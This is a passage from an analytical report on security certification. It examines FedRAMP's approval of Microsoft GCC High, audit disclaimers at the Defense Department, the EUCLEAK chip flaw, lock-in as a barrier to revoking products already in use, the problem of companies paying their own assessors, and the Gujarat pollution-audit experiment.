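FedRAMP's last review team also had direct evidence. It found fundamental problems in both services it examined, Exchange Online and Teams, which raises the question of what those results imply about the other 16 of the 18 services Wakeman listed.

Suppose the team had picked its two services at random. If only 4 of the 18 had such problems, the chance of picking two of them would be 4/18 × 3/17, or about 4 percent. With 9 faulty services, the chance would be 24 percent, and with 18 it would be certain. So two bad results make it unlikely that only a few services had problems, but half of them could still be fine. A reviewer who began by considering every number of faulty services from 0 to 18 equally likely should now expect about 12 of the 16 unexamined services to have problems, but should put the chance that all 18 do at only 16 percent.

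The team did not choose Exchange and Teams at random. Both are among the most heavily used products in the suite. The rest could be worse if Microsoft pays them less attention, or better if they are less complicated.

How much the team could infer about the other 16 services also depends on whether the problems shared a cause. The problems lay in scanning and repair, and a company may well use the same procedures for all its services. If Microsoft did, the team had found a problem with the company's procedures that probably affected all 18. If each service had its own staff and procedures, the team had found two separate problems and knew less about the rest. In either case, the team would learn little about encryption, which can be sound in a service whose owner is slow to install repairs.

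The reviewer made a similar inference in telling the Justice Department that the team found an issue each time it saw inside a "black box". This inference is harder to assess because the minutes that ProPublica quotes do not record how many boxes the team saw inside or how serious the issues were. A thorough reviewer can find some issue in almost any large system. To know whether Microsoft was unusual, we would need to know how often the same reviewers found comparable problems at Amazon or Google.

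Still, the two bad results mattered more than two good ones would have. They established that part of the suite fell short, even though the team could not tell about most of the rest. Two clean results could not have justified approving the suite, because they would have occurred about 7 percent of the time even if 13 of the 18 services were faulty.

### How auditors decline to give an opinion

Financial auditors have separate opinions for accounts that are wrong and accounts they cannot assess. If an organization's accounts are fair, the auditor issues a clean opinion, and if they are badly wrong throughout, an adverse one. If there is too little evidence to reach a conclusion, the auditor formally states this in a disclaimer of opinion. A qualified opinion covers a serious problem, actual or possible, in one part of otherwise fair accounts.

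Auditors call an obstacle to getting evidence a scope limitation. The records may have burned, or a manager may refuse to let the auditor count the stock in a warehouse. The auditor first looks for another way to get the same assurance. If there is none, the auditor issues a qualified opinion when the gap could affect only a limited part of the accounts, or a disclaimer when it could affect the accounts as a whole. The auditor does not have to show that the missing records conceal anything. An auditor may also resign if management created the obstacle and won't remove it.

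The US Defense Department, also called the Department of War, has received a disclaimer of opinion on all eight of its full audits, from fiscal 2018 through fiscal 2025. *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), a guide by the department's inspector general, attributes the latest disclaimer to a lack of sufficient reliable evidence. More than 1,600 auditors had worked on the accounts of the department, which had $4.7 trillion in assets.

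The auditors had also found plenty of faults. The DoW inspector general's web page *DoW Financial Statement Audit* lists $18.9 billion in unspent funds that the department had reported as spent. The department had also left the government property in its F-35 fighter program out of its accounts because it could not get reliable data about it. But the auditors could not tell from these faults how wrong the rest of the accounts were, so they disclaimed an opinion on the whole. Similarly, FedRAMP's reviewers had found definite faults in one part of GCC High but knew little about the rest.

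Auditors also examine units of the department separately. In fiscal 2025, 11 of the 21 units that received opinions got clean ones, 1 got a qualified opinion and 9 got disclaimers. The count makes the department look better than it is, because some of the nine are very large. Those 21 units got the same opinions the year before, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on that earlier audit found that the units with disclaimers held 44 percent of the department's assets and at least 68 percent of its budgetary resources.

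The latest result came on November 16, 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that 14 of 25 units had passed, up from 11, but that the department as a whole had failed again. The story does not name the type of opinion. The press usually calls the earlier disclaimers failures too, which misleads readers, because a disclaimer means the auditors could not establish whether the accounts were fair. The department's claim of clean opinions on more than 56 percent of its assets also needs some care, because it includes opinions that the department does not expect until January and February 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026).

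An auditor's admission that it cannot assess the accounts changes little if it has no consequences, and the disclaimers seem to have done the department little harm. Congress entrusted it with $1.3 trillion in the fiscal 2025 budget, and the administration is now seeking a record $1.5 trillion. Of the 2,485 problems that auditors reported to management in fiscal 2025, 1,911 were repeats from earlier years. Auditors had raised 622 of them every year since 2018, and 929 had no date for repair. A company whose auditor issued the same disclaimer could not use those accounts to sell shares to the American public, because the Securities and Exchange Commission would not accept them.

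Still, the disclaimers have been of some use. The number of reported problems fell by 427 in fiscal 2025, and Congress has set a deadline of December 31, 2028, for a clean opinion on the whole department. Auditors used to test mainly whether the department's record-keeping was reliable. Since fiscal 2026, they have been shifting to checking balances directly, which for inventory means traveling to every significant installation and counting what is there. The Marine Corps got a clean opinion this way in fiscal 2023, although its record-keeping still had serious weaknesses. DoW OIG warns that direct checking takes far more work and may leave those weaknesses in place. FedRAMP's second team tried something similar when it set the diagrams aside.

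FedRAMP also came close to a disclaimer when it stated in its cover report on GCC High that the product carried unknown risks. But an auditor issues a disclaimer in place of an opinion, so nobody can mistake it for a clean one. FedRAMP attached its warning to an approval, so an agency that checked only the Marketplace would have seen "Authorized."

### A confident evaluation that was wrong

An evaluator with plenty of evidence can still be wrong. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a flaw in security chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers of such chips. These chips are supposed to protect secret keys even when a thief is holding the device. Roche estimates that the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing.

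Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug into a computer or phone to prove their identity when they log in. The website sends the device a message, and the chip inside signs it with a private key, *d*, that is never supposed to leave the chip. For every signature the chip also draws a fresh secret number, *k*. It then computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where *h* is a digest of the message, *r* is a number derived from *k*, and *N* is a fixed public number. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, which anyone may see. With some rearranging, the same equation becomes

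d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can calculate the private key and make a working copy of the device's login for that account.

The chip leaked *k* while computing *k*⁻¹ because the time some steps took depended on the numbers involved. Roche could measure those times from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had tried to prevent this by first multiplying *k* by a random number, but that number was too small to hide *k*. An attacker has to open the device's case and needs a few minutes with the device and about €10,000 of equipment. Roche then needed about a day of computation, which he thought further engineering could cut to less than an hour. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group later reproduced the attack.

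The Common Criteria laboratories had the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion. Unlike FedRAMP's reviewers, they had good access, and they could read Infineon's source code, which Roche could not. The flaw was also within the scope of the evaluation, unlike the one in the IBM 4758, because the main purpose of these chips is to resist an attacker with physical access.

Their confidence may have been reasonable at the time. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on Infineon's method of computing *k*⁻¹, and he quotes a 2020 paper that described the method as safe, as far as was known. But it surprised him that such a sensitive calculation varied in duration at all, and this first drew his attention to it.

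If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 5 percent chance of catching the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been less than 2 percent. More likely, the evaluators shared methods and assumptions, so they overlooked the same things. In that case, the later evaluations added much less assurance than independent ones would have.

The certificates were still useful after they turned out to be wrong. Roche used the public certification records to work out which families of Infineon chips were probably affected. Infineon developed a repair, and Roche declined an offer to test it because he thought the laboratories, which could read the code, were better placed to check it. FedRAMP could not have made a comparable list for GCC High, since it did not know what most of the system's parts did with the data.

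Roche also advised people to keep using their YubiKeys. The devices protect against fake login pages, which are a far more common danger than a thief with laboratory equipment, and logging in without a YubiKey would be less safe. He could give that advice because he knew what the flaw was and what an attacker would need to exploit it.

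## How use before approval removes the option to refuse

FedRAMP's last review team recommended approving GCC High because a refusal would affect agencies that already used it. That reason had nothing to do with the product's security and existed only because FedRAMP's rules had let agencies adopt the product before the review ended.

### Installed base, lock-in and capture

A product's installed base is the set of users who already depend on it when the certifier decides. Those users are locked in if the expense and trouble of leaving would outweigh the benefit, even though they might choose a rival if they were starting from scratch. Suppose a department keeps its email in one cloud service and a rival is somewhat safer. The department may still be sensible to stay, because moving would require it to copy years of messages without losing any that the law requires it to keep, reconnect its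 other software, retrain its staff and authorize the new service.

Lock-in can lead a certifier to approve a product even if it dislikes the company, because refusal would disrupt too many existing users. This differs from regulatory capture, in which a certifier favors the company because it has come to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

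Capture and lock-in need different remedies. Replacing the reviewers, or barring officials from taking jobs with the companies they oversee, might fix capture but would do nothing about lock-in, because the new reviewers would have the same users to worry about. FedRAMP's 2024 review came close to testing this. A new director brought in a new team, which showed no sign of favoring Microsoft and wrote the review's harshest findings, but still recommended approval.

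### From one agency's approval to many users

Letting agencies use a product during its review may remove the certifier's option to refuse it. More agencies would adopt the product, and once they had built their work around it, leaving would be expensive. A refusal would then hurt the users as well as the vendor, so the certifier would approve the product with conditions. The evidence is much better for the start of this argument than for the end.

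FedRAMP's older rules allowed early use, and use then spread, at least for GCC High. ProPublica reported that the Justice Department's authorization signaled to others that the product met federal standards. The "In Process" listing on the Marketplace also helped, since companies publicize it and readers can mistake it for approval. Knightscope, which makes security robots, announced in a press release that it had "achieved" the stage. An article in the trade publication ITPro, *Aruba Central receives FedRAMP "In Process" designation*, called a network management service the first "FedRAMP-certified" product of its kind, although FedRAMP had not yet approved it. These examples show how a listing works as advertising, but not how many agencies adopted a product because of one.

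Only a minority of products gain enough users to make refusing them difficult. FedRAMP's 590 certified services had 3,320 active agency authorizations, an average of 5.6 each, according to GSA's *FSCAC July 27 2026 public meeting agenda and minutes* (2026), the record of a federal advisory committee on cloud security. Some services had hundreds, while others had one or none.

There is less evidence on the cost of leaving. ProPublica described withdrawal from a widely deployed technology as costly and technically challenging, but nobody has published an estimate for GCC High. The committee's figures suggest users tend to stay. The 216 services FedRAMP certified in about 2020 or earlier had an average of 9.5 active authorizations, compared with 3.4 for the 374 newer ones. And 57 percent of active authorizations had no expiration date, so those agencies have no deadline for deciding again. However,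 older products have had longer to find customers, and agencies do not always tell FedRAMP when they stop using a service.

The final step, in which the difficulty of refusing leads to approval, is the least certain. GCC High already had many users in October 2023, when Conrad ended the review anyway. Their dependence made refusal harder but not impossible, although his decision lasted less than a year.

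A vendor that expects this outcome also has less reason to cooperate. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a similar problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it will build levees to protect them. People who expect the levees therefore build on the plain anyway. A cloud provider that expects FedRAMP to protect existing users can likewise put its effort into gaining users rather than drawing diagrams. There is no evidence that Microsoft planned this, but the incentive exists either way.

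### What refusal costs and who gets the blame

A breach would also harm more people if the system is already widely used, which ought to make a certifier more willing to refuse approval. A simple model shows when this concern is strong enough to lead to refusal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 agencies use a cloud service that the certifier cannot assess. Each faces a 10 percent chance over the next five years of a breach that would cost it $200 million. A replacement service would lower that chance to 2 percent, but moving to it would cost each agency $10 million. Refusing to certify the current service would therefore save an expected $16 million in breach losses per agency, leaving the public $6 million better off per agency after the cost of moving.

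That result is the same for 2 agencies or 200, because each additional agency adds $16 million to the benefit of refusing and $10 million to the cost. If the certifier counted both in full, the number of agencies already using the system would not affect its decision.

But a certifier may not count both in full. When it refuses a product, agencies have to start moving at once, and they know whom to blame. A breach may never happen, or it may come years later under a different director, who can share the blame with the hackers, the vendor, the assessor and the agencies that accepted the risk. No one will thank the certifier for a breach that its refusal prevented. Suppose the certifier therefore gives the harm from breaches only half its true weight, and that an agency not yet using the service could choose the replacement for $1 million in extra effort.

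| Who decides, and when | Benefit of refusing, per agency | Cost of refusing, per agency | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, before agencies adopt | $16 million | $1 million | Refuse |
| The public, after agencies adopt | $16 million | $10 million | Refuse |
| The certifier, before agencies adopt | $8 million | $1 million | Refuse |
| The certifier, after agencies adopt | $8 million | $10 million | Approve |

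The certifier has the same evidence and the same opinion of the vendor before and after agencies adopt the service. It refuses the service before adoption but approves it afterward, even though refusal would still be better for the public.

This result depends on the certifier giving breaches only half their true weight. A certifier that gave them more than 62.5 percent would refuse even after agencies had adopted the service. This may help explain why Conrad ended the review soon after his call with the White House. The call led him to expect blame for a breach, which would have raised the weight he gave it, and support for a refusal, which would have made refusing easier. The model cannot separate the two effects.

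A popular service may also attract more attackers. If the chance of a breach rose from 10 to 15 percent because many agencies kept their data in one place, refusal would be worth $26 million per agency. Even at half weight, that is $13 million, which is more than the cost of moving. Wide use can therefore make refusal more attractive, if the certifier notices the added risk and can act on it.

All these figures assume that agencies leave when the certifier refuses. Suppose only 5 of the 20 leave, and the other 15 keep using the service and spend $2 million each on justifying it to auditors and revising contracts. Refusal then prevents $80 million in expected harm but costs $50 million for moving and $30 million for the agencies that stayed, so even the public gains nothing. GAO found that some agencies used cloud services outside FedRAMP, so partial departure is a realistic possibility, though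 nobody knows how many agencies would have left GCC High.

### The agency that signed first

An agency that sponsors a product should be a good source of evidence about it, because it has used the product, has its own security staff and will suffer if the product fails. It has good reason to look for faults before it signs an authorization. After it signs, any serious fault that FedRAMP finds is one the agency missed or accepted, and the official who signed has to explain why.

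Rogers therefore had a reason to press for FedRAMP's approval even if she sincerely believed the Justice Department's evaluation was sound. FedRAMP could not easily tell how much of her support rested on evidence about GCC High and how much on her position. The department's support was also weaker evidence than it appeared, since most sponsors would probably defend a decision they had already made.

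A sponsor that loses interest can cause the opposite problem by leaving a provider without a way to get approved, even though its product may be good. FedRAMP (2026) planned to open a limited, temporary route on August 10 for providers that had lost their sponsors. These providers must still meet the minimum security and documentation requirements. FedRAMP can judge their products without a sponsor defending an earlier signature, but it also lacks that sponsor's experience with the product.

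FedRAMP's newer certification route, 20x, removes more of the difficulty because FedRAMP certifies a service first, and agencies then use the evidence to make their own decisions. But the change cannot undo the authorizations agencies already issued. FedRAMP also did not expect to offer 20x as a formal option for Class D, its highest class, until early 2027.

Agencies can also commit themselves before they use a product. In a July memo, *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs' deputy chief information officer told officials not to require FedRAMP certification from companies competing for contracts. By the time the security staff look at a product, the department may have turned away its rivals. This lock-in is milder, because the department must still authorize a service before operating it and can refuse while no veteran's records depend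 on it. Under the memo, the winning company should also expect a request for data flow diagrams, the documents that FedRAMP never got for GCC High.

### What conditions can enforce

A conditional authorization is an approval that lists unresolved deficiencies and requires later work on them. The best argument for it is that refusal can leave a certifier with less influence. If FedRAMP refuses a provider, the provider has no further obligations to FedRAMP, and some agencies may keep using its product anyway. An approved provider has continuing duties to its customers and can lose its certification.

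This defense can be strong, as the earlier numbers show. Suppose the required work would cut each agency's chance of a breach from 10 to 4 percent. That would be worth $12 million per agency, and no agency would have to move. Refusal was worth $6 million after the cost of moving, so conditional approval is better for the public if the provider is more than 50 percent likely to do the work.

But once a certifier grants approval, it can no longer withhold it to influence the provider. While FedRAMP withheld approval, the effect on sales gave Microsoft a reason to satisfy the reviewers. Afterward, the main threat left was revocation, which a provider has reason to doubt if the certifier has just approved its product to avoid disrupting users. In the model, a certifier that did not refuse when weighing $8 million against $10 million will not revoke either, for the same reason.

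A written condition can change that calculation by making the certifier easier to blame. Suppose FedRAMP requires a repair by June, learns that the provider has not made it and does nothing. If hackers use the flaw in September, FedRAMP can hardly claim that the risk was unknown. Its director may then give the breach close to its full weight, which would favor revocation. This works only if someone checks in June. FedRAMP had few people left to do that, and agencies are an unreliable substitute because GAO found gaps in their own monitoring.

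FedRAMP has at least made it easier to see when an approval comes with conditions. In July 2026 it added to the Marketplace the status "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)", a separate notice for any provider working under a corrective action plan, and a dated history of FedRAMP's actions on each product's page. An agency browsing the site can now see that an approved product has problems, which the old status, "Authorized", did not show. However, FedRAMP has also removed the number of agencies reusing each product and the name of the agency that authorized it, so outsiders can no longer use those pages to see how many agencies a revocation would hurt or which agency has its own authorization decision to defend.

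### The 2026 inbox test

In 2026 FedRAMP threatened to revoke ten certifications over a far simpler failure than Microsoft's. The providers had not answered their email.

From January 5, 2026, FedRAMP required every provider to keep a working inbox for urgent security messages. The rule followed an emergency in 2025, when FedRAMP's messages about a government cybersecurity directive failed to reach many providers because of badly maintained inboxes. FedRAMP would test the inboxes each quarter by sending a message that asked the provider to fill in a form. Officials said they would not punish providers for failing the first test, MeriTalk reported, but FedRAMP published a schedule of rising penalties: public notice in March, removal from the Marketplace in May, and a three-month ban on relisting in July.

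In the first test, on March 9, FedRAMP wrote to the providers of 635 cloud products and got responses for about 80 percent of them, according to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026). In the third test, in July, the response rate was 99 percent. The penalties probably helped, although providers had also had time to correct their addresses. If FedRAMP had threatened revocation in March, it would have had to do so for well over 100 products at once, compared with only ten by July.

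FedRAMP (2026) named all ten in a public notice. They included Accenture's cloud business software, CGI Federal's Momentum suite, Aruba Central and a Forcepoint security service. The others were Knightscope's robot, Atom Power's vehicle-charging system, OpenWater's software for running awards, a University of Chicago research data service, Rectitude 369's government cloud, and a matching service from the organization that places American medical graduates in hospitals. FedRAMP had emailed the providers five times, looked for other contacts and asked agency customers for help. It gave the providers until August 4 to submit a plan to fix the problem and said it would otherwise revoke their certifications the next day.

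Whether it did so is unclear. No title on FedRAMP's list of public notices through December 1, 2026, announces a revocation, and its log of website changes through mid-November does not mention one. The providers may have sent plans in time, or FedRAMP may have removed some of them without a separate announcement.

FedRAMP may be strict with small suppliers and lenient with Microsoft, and the Knightscope case fits that explanation. FedRAMP's *Knightscope Autonomous Security Robot (Knightscope ASR)*, the product's Marketplace page, listed one agency authorization and no reuse in June 2026, so revocation would have inconvenienced almost nobody. A change of director does not explain the difference in treatment, because Waterman led FedRAMP during both the GCC High approval and the inbox test.

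But several of the ten belong to large companies, and FedRAMP did not publish how many agencies used each product. The failures were also very different, since anyone can spot an unfilled form and the provider can fix it in an afternoon, while judging GCC High's encryption took years of argument over what counted as enough evidence. To show that the installed base made the difference, we would need to see FedRAMP treat a dominant supplier and a minor one differently for the same failure.

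A better comparison may come in March 2027. FedRAMP (2026) has ordered all certified providers to follow new rules for finding and fixing vulnerabilities from December 7, 2026. Providers that need more time can keep their certifications until March 7 under a corrective action plan, with notice to all agencies. FedRAMP has said it will then revoke the certifications of any that still do not comply. The rules cover the same kind of work that its reviewers found lacking in Exchange Online and Teams. FedRAMP also considers monthly scanning insufficient, and most services certified under its older standard rely on it. If a large supplier misses the March deadline, FedRAMP will have to either revoke a certification that agencies depend on or not carry out its threat.

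Waterman has sounded willing to carry out such a threat. At a conference in July, he said of companies that cannot quickly fix dangerous flaws, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." But the trade publication Nextgov noted in *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) that he had not announced any new enforcement or the removal of any provider.

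### Certifiers that withdrew widely used products

Some products leave FedRAMP without any confrontation. The software company Atlassian announced in *Ending Trello's FedRAMP Low-Impact SaaS authorization* that Trello, its project-planning tool, would give up its status on September 1, 2026, because few agencies had adopted it. Atlassian made the decision itself and had little federal business to lose.

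Aviation is a much harder case. On May 25, 1979, an engine tore off a DC-10 airliner during takeoff from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. Inspectors then found cracks in the engine mounts of other DC-10s. On June 6 the Federal Aviation Administration suspended the DC-10's design certificate, which grounded all 138 in American fleets. It restored the certificate 37 days later, after tracing the damage to a maintenance procedure and requiring inspections.

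The agency grounded the aircraft even though airlines depended on it and thousands of passengers had to change their plans. The crash had reversed the usual incentive to keep a system in use, because the harm was no longer hypothetical and people would have blamed the agency for a second crash. The agency also had a specific fault to look for, so it could tell airlines what they had to do before flying the planes again. FedRAMP had neither a disaster linked to GCC High nor a single repair that would have settled its doubts.

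Google withdrew approval from a widely used security product without waiting for a disaster. Web browsers rely on certificates from approved companies to confirm that a website is genuine. In March 2017 Google's engineers accused one of those companies, Symantec, of failing to properly check at least 30,000 certificates, a figure Symantec disputed. By Google's account, Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of the web's valid certificates in 2015. Google's browser, Chrome, nevertheless stopped accepting Symantec's existing certificates in two stages, April and October 2018.

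Google gave website owners more than a year to prepare. An enormous number of sites were affected, but each could replace its certificate fairly easily and keep everything else. An agency leaving GCC High would have had to move its email, files and meetings.

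## Assessors chosen and paid by the company they assess

If assessors reported serious problems before agencies adopted a product, FedRAMP would less often have to choose between approving a doubtful product and disrupting its users. But under FedRAMP, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor, an arrangement called auditee-pays.

Letting companies choose and pay their assessors can make certificates less reliable in three ways. An assessor may go easy on a client to keep its business. A company may look for the assessor most likely to approve its product. And companies that would fail a strict scheme may apply to a weak one. The last two can happen even if every assessor is honest.

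Requiring companies to change assessors every few years reduces the reward for leniency, since the assessor will lose the client anyway, but the company can still choose a lenient replacement. Taking the choice of assessor away from the company addresses both problems, although it does nothing about selection if the company can go to a different scheme.

### When a lenient report pays

Suppose an assessor cares only about money and has found a serious problem in a client's product. It does better by leaving the problem out of its report if

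qB > pL

where *B* is the profit it expects from the client's future business and *q* is how much likelier the client is to leave after a critical report than after a lenient one. *L* is what the assessor would lose if the certifier took away its accreditation for the lenient report, and *p* is the chance of that happening.

As an invented example, suppose the client's future business is worth $1.5 million and a critical report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points (*q*). Honesty then costs the assessor an expected $600,000. Losing its accreditation would cost the assessor $10 million, but only if someone discovers the problem and traces it back to the assessor (a 10 percent chance) and the certifier then acts (a 30 percent chance). The combined probability, *p*, is 3 percent, so the expected penalty for leniency is $300,000, half the expected cost of honesty. Doubling the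 penalty would only make the two equal. If someone other than the client chose the assessor, *q* could fall to zero, and honesty would then cost the assessor nothing.

Outsiders are less likely to discover the problem in an opaque system. If the chance of discovery falls from 10 to 2 percent, the expected penalty falls to $60,000. The assessor is safer still if it leaves out a gap in the evidence rather than a known fault, because if a fault later turns up in a part of the system the assessor never saw, it can truthfully say that it did not know.

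Most assessors presumably care about more than money, so the inequality describes the pressure on them and does not predict what they will do. An assessor can also be lenient without making a false statement. An unnamed former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos on several FedRAMP accreditations told ProPublica that Microsoft's part in the process was like "leading the witness." This is one person's description, but it suggests that the client also influences what the assessor sees, which the inequality leaves out. Kratos said its work determines whether a company has documented its security controls accurately.

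### The payment terminals

The Ware Report of 1970 gave the testing to the buyer's side. Experts acting for the head of the agency responsible for the computer system would inspect it, and that official would decide how long and thorough the inspection should be. Murdoch and colleagues contrast this with the Common Criteria and FIPS-140, under which the vendor selects and pays the laboratory. A vendor who can choose the laboratory will prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

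Government bodies license the laboratories and can revoke a license for poor work. As of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case of this happening, and laboratories with high standards complained that those standards had lost them business. Strict laboratories were bearing the loss on the left side of the inequality, while lax ones faced little risk of the penalty on the right.

The researchers found flaws in several card payment terminals on the market that let an attacker capture PINs and card details. The relevant Common Criteria requirements said that a terminal had to be very likely to detect an added PIN-recording device or respond in a way that kept the PINs safe. The Ingenico i3300, which an attacker could defeat with a paperclip, had a compartment at the back with room for such a device. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks on it before the researchers published theirs.

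APACS, the British banking industry's representative body, ran the scheme that approved the i3300 terminal. It called such terminals "evaluated," not "certified," but vendors still claimed certification. GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the Common Criteria in Britain, seemed uninterested in protecting the Common Criteria name. Because no government body had taken part and outsiders could not learn which laboratory had done the evaluation, the laboratory faced little risk of losing its license or damaging its reputation.

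This case shows how far the expected penalty can fall, but it doesn't show that the vendor's money caused the laboratory to miss the flaw. The laboratory may have been incompetent, or its instructions may have been too narrow, and nobody outside the scheme could read its report to find out. Much of the harm fell on cardholders, who had no say in the matter. When they disputed withdrawals, banks sometimes accused them of carelessness or fraud and cited the certification in court, often without disclosing the certification report.

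### Why complexity makes shopping pay

Shopping for an assessor can corrupt the result even when no assessor does anything wrong. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp studied credit ratings, the grades that agencies such as Moody's give bonds based on how likely they are to default. The company selling the bonds pays for the rating and usually decides whether to publish it. Skreta and Veldkamp wanted to know why ratings became widely inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, even though sellers had been paying for them since the 1970s.

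They answered, in a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, that the products had become more complex. When an investment is simple, honest agencies give it nearly the same rating, so the seller gains little by hiding one. Publishing them all also reassures investors, who then pay more. But honest agencies disagree about complex investments, and past a certain level of complexity, the seller does better by publishing only the most favorable rating.

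The same logic applies to a security assessment. Suppose a product deserves a score of 70 and the pass mark is 80. If the product is simple, each assessor is equally likely to score it 2 points too high or too low, so it gets 68 or 72 and fails however many assessors the company tries. If the product is complex, the error is 20 points, so it gets 50 or 90. It then has a 50 percent chance of passing with one assessor, 75 percent if the company can try two and keep the better result, and 88 percent with three.

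Complexity also makes leniency easier, according to Skreta and Veldkamp. An assessor whose work calls for judgment can defend many different conclusions, so a client has more room to press for a favorable one than if the rules dictated the answer. Bergin complained that FedRAMP had no standard for data flow diagrams. This left Microsoft guessing what to draw, but it also gave the company's assessors room to accept whatever it drew.

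The evidence from finance fits this theory without proving it. Before the crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other debts into products called collateralized debt obligations, which defaulted far more often than ordinary corporate bonds with the same ratings. But the agencies could all have made the same honest mistake, such as underestimating how many homeowners would default at once, and Skreta and Veldkamp accept that this probably played some part. Their argument also assumes that buyers don't realize they are seeing the best of several ratings, because buyers who knew would discount that rating.

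A cloud provider can look for a lenient assessor by asking firms in advance how they would treat a weak spot. It is unlikely to commission several full assessments and keep the most favorable, because each one is a large job. Microsoft replaced Coalfire with Kratos, but there is no public evidence that it was looking for a more lenient assessor, and according to one FedRAMP reviewer, both firms privately had the same complaint.

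A system in which companies pay their own assessors may not keep a good record. It can work for decades on simple products and fail on complex ones under the same rules.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of what happens when a certifier changes those rules is a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

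Since 1996, a court order had required the state's more polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sent the results to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not serve one plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

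Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable in practice. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Given this gap, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the existing system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

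- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20 percent of the readings again, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

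Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual conditions at the plants under both systems.

The misreporting was clearest for particulate matter, the fine soot and dust in smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

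| System | Auditors' particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Back-check readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The reforms cut that gap to about 5 points but, as the table shows, did not end false reporting.

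Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so the reform's effect did not come only from attracting better auditors.

The higher fee alone did not make the auditors honest, either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more per plant, while doing the measurements properly cost them about 26,000 more. If nobody had been checking, an auditor could on average have made more money by taking the higher fee and inventing the numbers as before.

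### What the plants did, and what the experiment leaves open

The plants responded by polluting less. When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at those under the old system, a modest difference compared with the usual variation among plants. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for some of the difference. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

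However, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were threats to close the plant or orders to cut off its power, compared with under 10 percent when pollution was less than 50 percent over the limit. So honest reports changed behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest assessor's report on a cloud service would do little if the provider expected FedRAMP to approve the service anyway.

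The reforms were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without back-checks, they say, auditors would keep the higher pay without auditing any better, and without random assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency because plants would do the hiring. Some evidence supports paying for accuracy in particular, since the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped just as this pay began. But the researchers introduced it at all those plants at once, so something else might have caused the jump. The 80 percent figure comes from the final season, when all four reforms were in force.

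A bigger obstacle to applying the result to cloud services is that a security assessment is harder to check by repeating it than a pollution reading is. The colleges took samples at the same outlets with the same methods, so the regulator could detect a false reading by comparing two numbers. A second assessor of GCC High would have lacked the same diagrams as the first, and the two could have honestly disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient. Back-checks would work better on narrower questions, such as whether the traffic an assessor says it captured was encrypted, or whether its report mentions the documents it requested but never received.

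The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might have started colluding over a longer period. The central fund held money raised for the study, so the results provide little evidence about whether plants would have paid into such a fund willingly.

### The TRUSTe seal

Audits were mandatory for the Gujarat plants, so the experiment could not show which companies choose certification when it is voluntary. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied this question using TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. TRUSTe both assessed and certified applicants, relying mainly on what they said about themselves.

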